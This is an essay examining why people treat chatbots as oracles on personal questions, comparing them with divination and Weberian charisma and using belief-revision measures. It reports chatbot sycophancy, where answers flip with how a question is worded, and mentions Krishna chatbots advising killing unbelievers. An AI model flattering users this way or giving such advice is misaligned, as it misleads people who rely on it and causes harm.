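# Chatbots as oracles: why users grant AI systems authority and how it changes what they believe

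## What it means to treat a chatbot as an oracle

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary language. Most of what people ask them is mundane: code, emails, facts, homework. But some users also bring them questions about their own lives, and take the reply as the word of something that knows more than any person could. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compare this with a visit to the oracle at Delphi or to a medieval astrologer. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that runs inside a chatbot.)

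In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced a change in how ChatGPT would handle questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" The company wrote that ChatGPT should help the user think, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. It called this "guiding—not deciding". Presumably OpenAI saw a need for the policy because users were asking for decisions and getting them.

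Cheng and colleagues count a request as oracle use if it asks a chatbot for a judgement, interpretation or decision on a personal question, instead of material for reaching one's own. Asking "Does this text mean that she is upset?" is oracle use, but asking for a few possible readings of the text is not. Similarly, they call a reply oracular if it gives the user a judgement or decision instead of helping the user reach one. The reply doesn't always match the request. Under OpenAI's policy, the woman asks for a decision and gets help making her own, while someone who wanted only a list of options may find that the chatbot has picked one for him.

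The same researchers describe limits to the comparison with Delphi. Greek petitioners travelled a long way for an ambiguous answer and then had to work out what it meant, whereas a chatbot user types one sentence and gets a specific, confident reply. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, while the older oracles were indifferent to what petitioners hoped to hear.

### Consulting, trusting, deferring, obeying

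The woman's question could involve any of four things, and it is easy to run them together.

Consulting a chatbot just means asking it something. A user may ask because she is bored or wants to see how her doubts look in writing, so we can't infer what she will believe from the fact that she asked.

Trust is an attitude towards the source. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People do not always act in line with the trust they report. In one experiment the paper describes, people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, and the trust they reported differed so much from the trust they showed that the experimenters coined the term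 "trust reliance paradox".

A user defers to a chatbot when she lets its judgement settle a question because she sees it as a more capable judge than herself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes deference on hard questions in roughly this way.

Obeying means acting on the reply, as when she leaves him because it recommended leaving. Deference and obedience usually occur together, but she might come to believe that she ought to leave and then stay anyway. She might also follow the advice while half suspecting that it is wrong, to be done with deciding. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues blamed "decision overwhelm" for the habit of asking ChatGPT what to do.

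Distinguishing these matters because most evidence covers only one or two of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a large sample of conversations and picks out questions like "Should I…?" Such records show that people consult Claude but, as Anthropic acknowledges, cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards.

Even someone close to a user can find it hard to tell whether the user deferred to a chatbot or only wanted its agreement. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman it calls Claire describes a boyfriend, John, who took their conflicts to ChatGPT and then ended the relationship, mostly, he claimed, because of distance. Claire doubts that the decision was ever his own, since he "would only tell it the bad things". She may be right, but he may equally have decided first and then sought agreement, and the chat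 log would look much the same.

### Authority and reliability

A person who defers to a source grants it epistemic authority, meaning authority in matters of knowledge. They take its word as a reason to believe a claim, without checking the grounds for it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's recommended treatment without first reviewing the research.

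A source's reliability is how often it is right on questions of a given kind, whether or not anyone believes it. Authority comes from users, who can give it to an unreliable source or withhold it from a reliable one. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) write that users "grant" authority to models, and that doing so is not always justified or safe.

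Philosophers disagree about what makes someone an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, separates objectivist definitions, which require an authority to actually be in a better position to know, from subjectivist ones, which require only that someone believes it is. Lange finds a hybrid definition that requires both promising. The subjectivist definition suits the question of why people believe chatbots, because calling a chatbot an authority in the objectivist sense already assumes that it deserves to be believed. Lange also treats authority as relative to the person who defers. Unlike an expert, who has to know more than most people in the community, an authority only has to know more than the person asking, so a chatbot that specialists find mediocre could still be an authority for a layperson. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight an authority's word should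 carry. Some hold that it should replace a person's own reasons altogether, a view known as pre-emption.

Knowing things is also different from having standing to advise. Alnasser and colleagues distinguish a user who objects "Your reasoning is flawed" from one who objects "You're not qualified to advise on this." The woman could accept everything the chatbot said about how relationships fail and still object that it has never met her boyfriend.

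Experience keeps the authority people grant an ordinary machine roughly in line with its reliability. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take. The owner hears it finish late, and after a few loads she stops believing the display. A chatbot's errors are harder to notice, partly because people seldom check for them. According to a figure Lack and colleagues cite, under 1 per cent of people click through from Google's AI-written search summaries to check the source, though some of the rest may not care much about the answer.

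Reliability is even harder to judge for personal questions. If the woman leaves her boyfriend, she never finds out how staying would have gone. Cheng and colleagues point out that such questions have no answer that everyone would accept as correct. A chatbot's reliability on them may not even be well defined. Researchers have therefore mostly studied reliance on AI using questions with checkable answers. Applying their results to break-ups and career changes assumes that people treat both kinds of question alike.

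### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers first tune those numbers on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. They then train it further by rewarding replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. To answer a question, the program takes the conversation so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text they are continuing. The program has no stored verdict on the woman's boyfriend to look up.

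A chatbot computes each token through a vast number of arithmetic operations on numbers that no person chose, so its developers cannot fully trace an answer either. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its method for tracing the computation inside Claude captured only a fraction of it, even on short, simple prompts. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Computer Weekly quotes it, describes the behaviour of such models as often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

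Many chatbots now display a chain of reasoning before the answer, but Lack and colleagues argue against treating it as the missing trace. Generating intermediate steps often makes the final answer more accurate, but several studies have found that the steps do not always reflect how the model reached it, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. A user who has read the displayed reasoning has therefore not necessarily checked the grounds for the answer. The answer may still be right. A good doctor may be unable to say how she recognised a disease, but her patients can still judge her by her results if they see them.

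### Two measures of belief revision

Belief revision is the change in what a person believes, or how strongly, after new information. For questions with a numerical answer, researchers usually measure it by the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

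Suppose she first guesses 40, the advice is 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 out of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

When people receive someone else's estimate, they typically move their own about 30 per cent of the way towards it. That is less than they should, at least when the two estimates are independent and about equally good, because averaging the two would then usually be more accurate. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants to find what affects this figure. They detected no effect of age, gender or culture, but people moved 32 per cent of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice.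 These studies predate ChatGPT, but they show that changing only how an adviser is described can change people's beliefs by a fair amount.

The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. Someone who guesses 40, hears 41 and settles on 43 gets a weight of 3. When the advice equals the estimate, the formula divides by zero, a problem that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) raises. This matters for chatbots because a reply that merely confirms what the user already thought may leave her far more certain, which this measure can't detect.

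Averages can also mislead. Love and colleagues note that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and accepts it fully the rest of the time. Similarly, a group in which a few users defer completely can have the same average as one in which everyone defers slightly. For answers that are not numbers, researchers often count how many people switch to the advice, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists as "switch fraction".

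The other measure compares a person's new belief with the one she ought to have, given what she thought beforehand. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the belief she ought to have, and *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies it to sources of differing reliability. Suppose a user gives a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the chatbot affirms it. She thinks the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, whether a claim is true or false. Out of 100 claims like this one, she expects 30 to be true, of which the chatbot would affirm 21, and 70 to be false, of which it would wrongly affirm 21. Its affirmation is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, so she should now give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true.

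Now suppose she thinks the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time. It would affirm 28.5 of the 30 true claims and 3.5 of the 70 false ones, so she should be about 89 per cent confident in a claim it affirms (28.5 out of 32). In terms of odds, the rule multiplies her starting odds (3 to 7) by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the chatbot is to affirm a claim if it is true than if it is false. That ratio is 7/3 in the earlier case and 19 in this one.

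The claim and the reply are the same in both cases, so the 39-point gap is the effect of perceived authority. The calculation does not use the chatbot's actual reliability, which matters only for judging whether the user was right to change her belief so much. If the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, the user who ends at 89 is much too sure, and if it is right 95 per cent of the time, the user who stops at 50 is too sceptical.

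A chatbot's agreement is strong evidence for a claim only if the chatbot is much less likely to affirm false claims than true ones. If a chatbot affirms 95 per cent of true claims but also 70 per cent of false ones, because it tends to agree with whatever users say, then a user who is 30 per cent confident in a claim should become only about 37 per cent confident after the chatbot affirms it.

The example also holds her opinion of the chatbot fixed, but in practice that opinion changes too. Collins and colleagues gave people claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and attributed them to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The speaker's perceived reliability affected how far a claim changed people's beliefs, and an unexpected claim lowered their opinion of the speaker. One of the models they tested assumes that a source is either fully reliable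 or no better than a coin flip. Under that model, a user who expects the chatbot to be right 70 per cent of the time gives it a 40 per cent chance of being fully reliable. After it affirms a claim she thought unlikely, she should raise the claim's probability to 50 per cent, as before, but lower the chatbot's chance of being fully reliable to about 29 per cent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) stresses that real people often follow cruder rules than this, so the theorem is a standard for judging how they update their beliefs, not a description of how they think.

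### Four explanations of the authority

There are several possible explanations for why a user would put a chatbot's reliability at 95 per cent rather than 70. Consulting a chatbot may work like divination, the practice of getting answers from a source that supposedly knows what ordinary inquiry cannot reach. Cearns (2026) makes this comparison in *Artificial intelligence* because both rely on people's trust in processes they cannot see into. The chatbot's authority may also work like charisma in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, which rests on followers' recognition of extraordinary powers. A more ordinary explanation is that people habitually follow automated aids instead of checking for themselves, and have carried the habit over to chatbots. Or the trust may be mostly earned, in which case users believe chatbots because of what Lange calls the track-record argument, that a person gets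 closer to the truth by siding with a source that reliably outperforms her.

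## The view that chatbots gain authority as divination does

People who compare chatbots with oracles usually mean that people have long believed answers from sources whose workings nobody could follow, and that chatbots share some of the features that made those sources believable. They rarely mean that users take ChatGPT for a god. Whether the comparison is right depends on what made those sources believable, which is easiest to see in a single well-documented oracle.

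### The Zande poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among the Azande of central Africa between 1926 and 1930 and described their oracles in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology retells his account of the most important oracle, which used poison and chickens.

Suppose a man suspected his wife of adultery. An operator put a liquid poison made from a forest creeper into a fowl's beak, and the man asked the poison to kill the bird if she was guilty and spare it if she was not. Some birds died at once, while others recovered or showed no effect. He then had to repeat the test on a second fowl. If the first bird had died, he asked the poison to spare the second if the first answer was true. If the first had lived, he asked it to kill the second if that answer was true. The verdict was valid only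 if one bird died and the other lived. If both died or both lived, the results contradicted each other and the man had no answer.

Because of this reversal, nobody could tilt the verdict just by preparing a strong batch of poison, as long as one bird's fate did not affect the other's. Suppose the poison kills 70 per cent of birds, whatever the question. With a single test, 70 per cent of wives would be found guilty. With two tests, a guilty verdict needs a death and then a survival, which happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of the time. An innocent verdict needs a survival and then a death, which is also 21 per cent likely. The mathematician John von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin. But the other 58 per cent of consultations end in contradiction. If the outcomes were pure chance, the Azande would have seen their oracle contradict itself at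 least half the time, however strong the poison.

When their poison oracle failed, the Azande could blame a broken taboo, angry ghosts, or gatherers who had brought back the wrong variety of poison. Evans-Pritchard called these "secondary elaborations", meaning explanations of a failed verdict that leave trust in the oracle intact. A chatbot user can similarly blame a vague question or an out-of-date model, and she will sometimes be right, since the wording and the model do affect the answer.

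Evans-Pritchard considered the Azande competent reasoners. When a granary collapsed on people sitting under it, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they also wanted to know why it fell while those particular people were underneath. Witchcraft explained this, and the oracle could identify the witch. Its verdicts had the force of law, and a man could not avenge a killing without the oracle's authorisation. Yet it is hard to think of any observation that would have shown such a verdict to be wrong, and much the same is true of a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a boyfriend.

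### Why people believe oracles

Hong's *Divination* (2025) surveys scholars' theories of the practice. Early writers such as Edward Tylor (1871) and James Frazer (1890) treated divination as a kind of magic, and magic as a mistake. As Hong reports, Tylor thought of divination as a parasite on sounder ways of getting information. Robin Horton (1967) was more generous. He compared African religious thought with scientific theory, since both explain events by causes that people cannot see directly. He thought they differed in how people respond to failure. Scientists are supposed to let a failed prediction count against the theory, whereas believers in an oracle are reluctant to let a failed verdict count against the spirits. Horton's critics found the comparison condescending, and one, Stanley Tambiah, doubted that people consult oracles to theorise at all.

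If belief in oracles is a mistake, its persistence among so many people needs explaining. Part of Hong's explanation is that people report an oracle's successes more readily than its failures. If an oracle is right half the time, and its clients mention every success but only one failure in four, then out of 100 consultations a neighbour will hear of 50 successes and 12 or 13 failures, and conclude that the oracle is right 80 per cent of the time. The neighbour's only mistake is to overlook the unreported failures.

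Other anthropologists set aside whether the answers were true and asked what divination does for a community. George Park argued in 1963 that it makes decisions legitimate. A headman who moves a village will make fewer enemies if an oracle told him to than if he simply wanted to. Victor Turner studied diviners among the Ndembu, who toss figurines in a basket and read the ones that land on top. He thought the diviners brought hidden family conflicts into the open, where people could deal with them. Omar Khayyam Moore suggested in 1957 that the Naskapi of Labrador, who consulted an animal's shoulder blade about where to hunt, benefited from the randomness because it kept them from hunting the same places until the game ran out. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the poison oracle during his stay, and found it as good a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew.

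These benefits may be real, but they don't explain why anyone believes the verdict. A Naskapi hunter consults a shoulder blade to find out where the animals are, not to randomise his route. The Nuosu of south-west China also use divination chiefly to get information for later decisions, and they care a good deal about whether it is accurate. Hong therefore puts cognition first, arguing that a practice persists because it seems plausible to the people who use it. The social benefits would then depend on the belief, since the headman's rivals would have little reason to accept the move if the villagers thought the oracle's answers were arbitrary.

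An oracle can settle some disputes without anyone thinking it accurate, but when the question is one of fact, its power to settle the dispute seems to require that people think it gets the facts right. Football teams let a coin toss decide who kicks off, though nobody supposes that the toss reveals anything, but nobody would let a coin toss decide which neighbour had killed his brother.

In *Why divination?*, Boyer notes that diviners very often display "ostensive detachment": they demonstrate that their words are not their own. They cast lots, go into a trance, or wait to see whether a chicken dies. Listeners normally discount advice from someone who may have a stake in the matter. When they can see that no interested person chose the answer, they have less reason to discount it, and Boyer thinks this alone gives divination an advantage over ordinary testimony. It also helps to explain why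 groups turn to oracles when someone is about to be blamed for a misfortune. A man who names a witch on his own authority looks as if he is pursuing a grudge, but the group can unite behind a verdict that none of its members made.

But detachment only removes a reason to disbelieve an oracle. A tossed coin is as detached as the poison the Azande gave to chickens, so they must also have thought that the poison was in a position to know the answer. Users can easily believe this of a chatbot, because its developers trained it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

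Martin Holbraad objects to attempts to explain why people believe oracles. He studied Ifá, an Afro-Cuban form of divination with palm nuts, whose practitioners hold that its god, Orula, never lies. Holbraad concludes that anthropologists should stop asking why practitioners are mistaken and ask what sort of truth a verdict has if doubting it makes no sense. The oracles of computer science have a similar status. In 1939 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that supplies answers a computing machine cannot work out, and its answers are correct by definition. Holbraad's approach to Ifá doesn't carry over very well to chatbots, because their makers warn that chatbots make mistakes and most users have noticed one.

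### The argument that chatbots work like oracles

Webb Keane, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Michigan, has developed the comparison between chatbots and divination. He and the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro wrote about "godbots", chatbots that answer moral questions, often in the voice of Krishna or Jesus. He extended the argument to chatbots in general with the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari.

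Keane and Shapiro (2023) focus mainly on opacity in *Deus ex machina*. They argue that any explanation of how a chatbot reached its answer would be at least as long and complicated as the program itself. When a process that nobody can explain produces surprising results, they say, it looks like magic. The chatbot also looks like a god because it has no body and has access to more information than any human. They compare it with divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba, where traditionalists read animal entrails and use a method like casting lots. The Sumbanese keep these methods for uncertain and troubling situations, especially moral and political ones, and don't try to explain how they work. Keane and Shapiro suspect that the lack of explanation is part of the methods' power.

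Keane and Tewari (2026), in *Why Millions of People Are Turning to AI*, stress that secrecy is not the source of the opacity, which remains even when a company publishes every number in its model. The model can surprise even its developers. When Anthropic had two copies of Claude talk to each other, the conversation drifted toward consciousness and mystical themes, although nobody had trained the model to do that.

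Keane and Tewari find the same opacity in older methods that rely on chance. In the Hindu practice of Ram Shalaka, a person with a question puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads from that square to a verse of scripture. No one can say how the finger's position relates to the question. According to Keane and Tewari, this makes the source seem mysterious and the answer seem disinterested.

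Keane had already applied the point about disinterest to chatbots in an interview, the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023). He said that when a person tells him what to do, he can take into account who they are and any history between them. But advice from an algorithm seems to have a "cool, objective superiority", he said, because people can't see its human sources. He added that people have great faith in the wisdom of crowds, and that they think a chatbot seems to have pooled what everybody knows.

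The way chatbots talk may also matter. In 2023 Keane found that Ask Delphi, a website for moral questions, gave decisive answers and ignored complications. He recalled President Truman's supposed wish for a one-armed economist, who couldn't say "on the other hand". In another interview, the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, he said people have a strong tendency to project intentions and deep thoughts onto anything that seems to use language as they do.

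Users don't have to be religious to grant chatbots this authority. Keane insists that people who pride themselves on being rational are susceptible too, because they need only feel that AI surpasses humans. Keane and Tewari say that they are not calling ChatGPT the new Delphic oracle, and that they don't think most people regard AI as divine.

A few people use chatbots for literal divination. Some in China ask them to tell fortunes, and in *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026), the journalist Sam Kestenbaum describes Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. These Americans see the program as a channel to spirits that were always there, like a Ouija board but much faster, and don't think it is alive. Boyer's idea fits them well because they believe the message has an author beyond the machine. But they are weak evidence that chatbots create authority. One of them, a man in Mississippi,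 claims he had been hearing from a spirit called Verya for years before ChatGPT existed.

### Opacity and detachment are different things

Keane and Tewari derive both mystery and apparent disinterest from the use of chance, but a source can have one without the other. People can see everything that happens in a lottery machine with a glass drum, and they trust the draw partly for that reason. They tend to suspect a committee that meets in secret of serving its own interests. Most people could not explain how a calculator works, but they don't revere it. So opacity alone seems a poor explanation of authority. It may add to authority when people already think the source knows a lot, which experiments could test by varying how much users understand about the machine.

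Detachment looks like a more promising explanation, but chatbots only partly have it. The Zande questioner watched the bird die or recover. A chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance, which resembles casting lots, but the user doesn't see this happen. She sees only that no person is answering, and that may be enough. Her best friend might want her single again and her mother might want grandchildren, while ChatGPT has no obvious stake in her decision.

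People did shape the answer, as OpenAI's policy on break-up questions shows. Keane and Shapiro themselves say that AI, like divination, seems independent of its makers but isn't. They recall that Cicero worried about charlatans using divination to manipulate people, and report that some Krishna chatbots have advised killing unbelievers and supporting India's ruling party. A user who keeps the makers in mind has a reason to discount what the chatbot tells her, just as she would if it came from her mother.

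Delphi suggests how people can see a mind behind fluent language and still believe the answers are detached, even though a mind could have motives. The Greeks believed the oracle's answers came from Apollo, who had a mind, and what mattered was that the priestess had not made them up. A chatbot user might similarly imagine an intelligence with no interest in how her relationship turns out. But Keane and his co-authors don't show that users think this way. They argue from historical parallels, which can show that a belief is possible and familiar but not that it influences people when they use ChatGPT.

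Part of Keane and Shapiro's 2023 argument is also out of date. They complained that chatbots would not give their sources or explain their reasoning, but many now do both, though imperfectly. If users trust the newer chatbots at least as much as the older ones, that would count against the idea that chatbots' authority came from their hidden workings. It would not count against the idea that it came from detachment, since a list of links doesn't make the answer come from someone with a stake in it.

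### Scarce, ambiguous and indifferent

Cheng and colleagues, who contrast chatbots with Delphi, describe the old oracles as hard to reach, ambiguous and indifferent to the client. That description fits Delphi but fits other oracles less well, and the exceptions help show which differences between oracles and chatbots matter.

Chatbots differ from traditional oracles most clearly in ease of access, but some traditional oracles were also cheap and easy to consult. The Azande had a rubbing board, a small wooden instrument that a man could carry with him and question whenever he liked. They trusted it much less than the poison oracle, which required chickens. If expense and ceremony are part of what gives an oracle its authority, a free chatbot should have little. Some users grant it a lot, which suggests that they have other grounds.

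Those grounds may come from the other things people use chatbots for. The Sumbanese don't read entrails to settle ordinary farming questions, but a chatbot user may ask the same program to fix a spreadsheet and to judge her boyfriend. If it did well with the spreadsheet, she has some reason to listen to it about the boyfriend, although success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Tylor's remark about parasites seems to apply better here than to the Azande, whose poison oracle didn't do such everyday tasks. The chatbot's authority on personal questions would then come from its competence at other tasks and wouldn't require mystery.

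Oracles have had authority whether their answers were plain or obscure. The poison oracle answered yes or no. Among the Kalanga of Botswana, diviners throw four pieces of ivory, each with a marked and an unmarked face, which gives sixteen possible results. Most people know the plain meaning of each result, but the diviner surrounds it with riddles and figures of speech, drawing on what he knows of the client's circumstances. Cheng and colleagues add that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions. A user who leaves out half the story still gets a complete and confident answer, because the program fills in what is missing. A Kalanga client may also get a confident reading, but the diviner probably knows what the client left out.

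Telling clients things that suit their situation is an old practice, which complicates the claim that oracles were indifferent. Poison could not respond to who was asking, but human diviners often knew who was asking and adapted what they said. Turner's Ndembu diviner had to judge the balance of power between factions in a family before naming anyone as a witch. David Zeitlyn, who has studied several kinds of divination, stresses that diviner and client usually work out the meaning together.

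Hau and Krause-Jensen (2025) compare the user, rather than the machine, to a shaman. A user who phrases the question, asks again when the reply disappoints her and decides which parts to take seriously is doing much of what a diviner does. On this reading, she has more control over the outcome than the word "oracle" suggests. But she is also the client, and nobody else involved knows the family. Claire complained that her boyfriend told ChatGPT only the bad things, which would have been a harder complaint to make about a diviner who lived nearby and knew them both.

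The most serious difference is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. The woman might ask, "I'm so unhappy, should I leave him?" and be told to leave, then ask the next day, "We've been through so much together, should I stay?" and be told to stay. The Azande would have thrown out this result, as they did when both chickens died. A chatbot user doesn't have to ask the reversed question, so she may never find out that the answer depended on how she worded it.

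The analogy with divination holds best for detachment, although a chatbot's detachment is an appearance. Its reply seems independent of what anyone wants, so a user treats it as a second opinion. To the extent that the program has picked up her leaning and repeated it, she is only hearing her first opinion again. The analogy also holds for secondary elaborations, the excuses that explain away a wrong answer, because these are easy to find. Chatbots and divination are both opaque, but the argument that opacity produces belief is much weaker.

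### The benefit of interpreting for oneself

An oracle may do its clients some good even if its answers are no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from having to formulate the question and noticing one's own reaction to the reply, rather than from the answer itself. They cite experiments with coin flips, in which people's feelings about the outcome reflected preferences they already had. Someone who is disappointed when the coin comes up "leave", for example, learns that they want to stay. In another study they cite, people found an AI system that made guesses about them useful for self-reflection, whether or not the guesses were accurate.

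This argument is too charitable as an account of oracles in general. The man who suspected his wife of adultery wanted to know whether she had committed it, and he could not learn that from his feelings when the chicken died. The argument works for questions whose answers depend largely on what the client wants. Many personal questions that people ask chatbots are like that, so the argument may fit chatbot users better than it fits the Azande.

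It doesn't depend on ambiguity either, although Cheng and colleagues give ambiguity some importance. A coin flip gives a specific answer. It helps because the person flipping the coin doesn't think it knows anything, and so feels free to overrule it. Someone who believed the coin knew best would take her disappointment as a sign that the truth was painful, and leave him anyway. She can therefore learn less from disliking an answer when she grants its source more authority.

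A chatbot could in principle serve the same purpose as a coin toss, which helps her because her reaction to the result shows her what she wants. But a chatbot that recommends leaving will usually give several good reasons, which a coin can't do, and these may persuade her to dismiss the feeling she should have listened to. And if the chatbot infers from her question which answer she hopes for, it will give that answer, and she will have no unwelcome verdict to react to.

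## The view that chatbots gain authority as charismatic leaders do

On the charisma view, users believe a chatbot because they have come to see it as a particular, exceptional adviser that keeps proving itself to them. This is nearly the opposite of the divination view, on which users believe the answers because no person seems to have chosen them. The idea of charismatic authority comes from Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist who wanted to know why people obey others without being forced to.

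### Weber's three types of authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguishes authority from power. Power is the chance of getting one's way despite resistance, so a robber with a gun has it. Authority requires some voluntary submission, and it usually lasts only if people believe its holder has a right to command them. Weber sorts authority into three types by the grounds for that belief.

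People accept legal authority, which Weber also calls rational, because they believe in a set of rules and in the right of officeholders under those rules to give orders. A taxpayer obeys a tax inspector, but only about tax, and owes the inspector no personal loyalty. Traditional authority rests on belief in the sanctity of old customs. The subjects of a hereditary chief are loyal to him personally, but custom limits what he can ask of them. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Weber meant the types as simplified models and expected most real cases to mix them.

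Weber took the word "charisma" from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. A charismatic person has a quality that leads others to treat him as superhuman, or at least as having powers that ordinary people lack. Weber's examples include prophets, war heroes, shamans and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. Weber thought Smith might have been a swindler, but this didn't matter for his purposes because charisma depends only on how followers regard the leader.

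Followers' recognition therefore makes charisma valid. But the followers believe that the leader already has the gift and that they have a duty to acknowledge it. Weber remarks that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on the masses' attitude toward him. Likewise, a user who granted a chatbot charisma would feel that she had only noticed how wise it was.

Followers also keep wanting proof of a leader's gift, originally in the form of miracles. He will probably lose his authority if he fails for long, and above all if his leadership does not benefit his followers. Weber gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods and might even have to abdicate, because disasters showed that he lacked the gift.

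Pure charisma also conflicts with ordinary life. The leader's helpers are disciples who answer a call and have no salaries, careers or fixed duties. They live on gifts or plunder and look down on earning a regular income. The leader is not bound by rules or precedents and imposes new obligations on his followers, who may change their whole outlook as a result.

This arrangement seldom survives the leader's death and his followers' need to make a living. Charisma then passes into custom or office, a process Weber called routinisation. It may become hereditary, so that a son rules because of his father's blood, or it may attach to a position, as when ordination gives a priest the power to administer sacraments whatever his personal qualities.

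### Whether a machine can have charisma

In everyday speech charisma means personal magnetism, and many scholars of leadership have used the word in much the same way. *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber* (Barisione, 2023) traces how it came to mean being popular, then looking good on television, and most recently being an influencer. If charisma is a set of traits and techniques, whether a chatbot has it depends on how it is built. *Computational Charisma* (2023) proposes a blueprint for building charismatic AI. According to the paper, developers can train a system to appear charismatic even if it experiences nothing, and charismatic techniques can make a speaker seem more competent and worthy of respect.

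Weber's emphasis on recognition leads to a different test, in which charismatic authority depends on having devoted followers rather than on personal qualities such as a fine voice. By this test, a chatbot has charisma if its users believe it has exceptional powers and are devoted to it for that reason. What goes on inside the machine is irrelevant, just as it was irrelevant whether Joseph Smith believed his own revelations. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) quotes a Hindu monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda, as saying that AI "can't actually transmit spirituality". He may be right about spirituality, but that would not settle whether chatbots have charisma, which depends on what their listeners think.

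Weber's definition of charisma refers to "an individual personality", but Barisione argues that much of Weber's writing takes a broader view. Weber always held that charisma is personal in its original, pure form, and his late lectures on politics and science as vocations treat it as purely personal. But large parts of his earlier writing also place it in institutions, rituals of investiture and types of role, and describe circumstances as activating it, as when a drought makes people look for a magician or an enemy attack makes them look for a warlord. Barisione calls charisma that goes beyond an individual's qualities "metapersonal".

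This gives limited support to the case for machines. If a role can carry charisma, then perhaps the role of an all-knowing adviser can, and a user going through a break-up may be looking for someone to fill it. But Barisione is writing about political leaders, and in his examples a human being always fills the role. Weber never had to consider whether something other than a person could have charisma. The recognition test seems to me the better guide, because it is the part of Weber's theory that explains why people obey. By that test, machines can have charisma in principle, and whether any chatbot does depends on its users.

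### From robot leaders to personal gurus

*The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'* (Gladden, 2014), written eight years before ChatGPT, may be the first detailed attempt to apply Weber's idea to machines in this way. Gladden starts from a standard list of the ways one person can have power over another, two of which matter here. Expert power comes from a belief that someone has useful skills. Referent power comes from admiring someone, feeling close to them or wanting their approval. Gladden treats charismatic authority as a form of referent power.

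Gladden draws mostly on science fiction and robot design to describe robots that might lead people through moral superiority, superhuman knowledge or romantic appeal. The robot with superhuman knowledge is the closest to a chatbot. People would follow it because its knowledge is "intoxicating", whether or not that knowledge is useful to them. If they followed it only because it was good at solving their problems, that would be expert power.

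This distinction is probably the most useful part of Gladden's paper, because it shows how much proponents of the charisma view have to establish. Suppose the woman who asks whether to leave her boyfriend takes ChatGPT's advice because it has given her good advice before. She is then deferring to it as she would to an expert, which can be explained without Weber. The charisma view adds something only if she is drawn to the chatbot itself and gives its advice more weight than its record justifies.

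Gladden also argues that people will never decide to obey robots. Their obedience will grow out of many small acts, and they will discover it afterwards. People may well come to rely on chatbots this way, but it doesn't fit charisma well. Weber describes the recognition of a leader as complete personal devotion, born of enthusiasm or of "despair and hope", and he uses a separate term, discipline, for prompt obedience that comes from habit. Someone who checks with ChatGPT before every email because she always has is an example of discipline in Weber's sense.

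Shipley (2026) makes the argument about present-day chatbots in *The Guru in Your Pocket*. Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements at Michigan State University, grants that AI has no charisma in the ordinary human sense, but thinks users can enter "something resembling a charismatic relationship" with it. A chatbot replies almost at once, speaks to the user directly, adapts to her circumstances and remembers what she said before. It also confidently answers questions that have no correct answer, such as what her suffering means.

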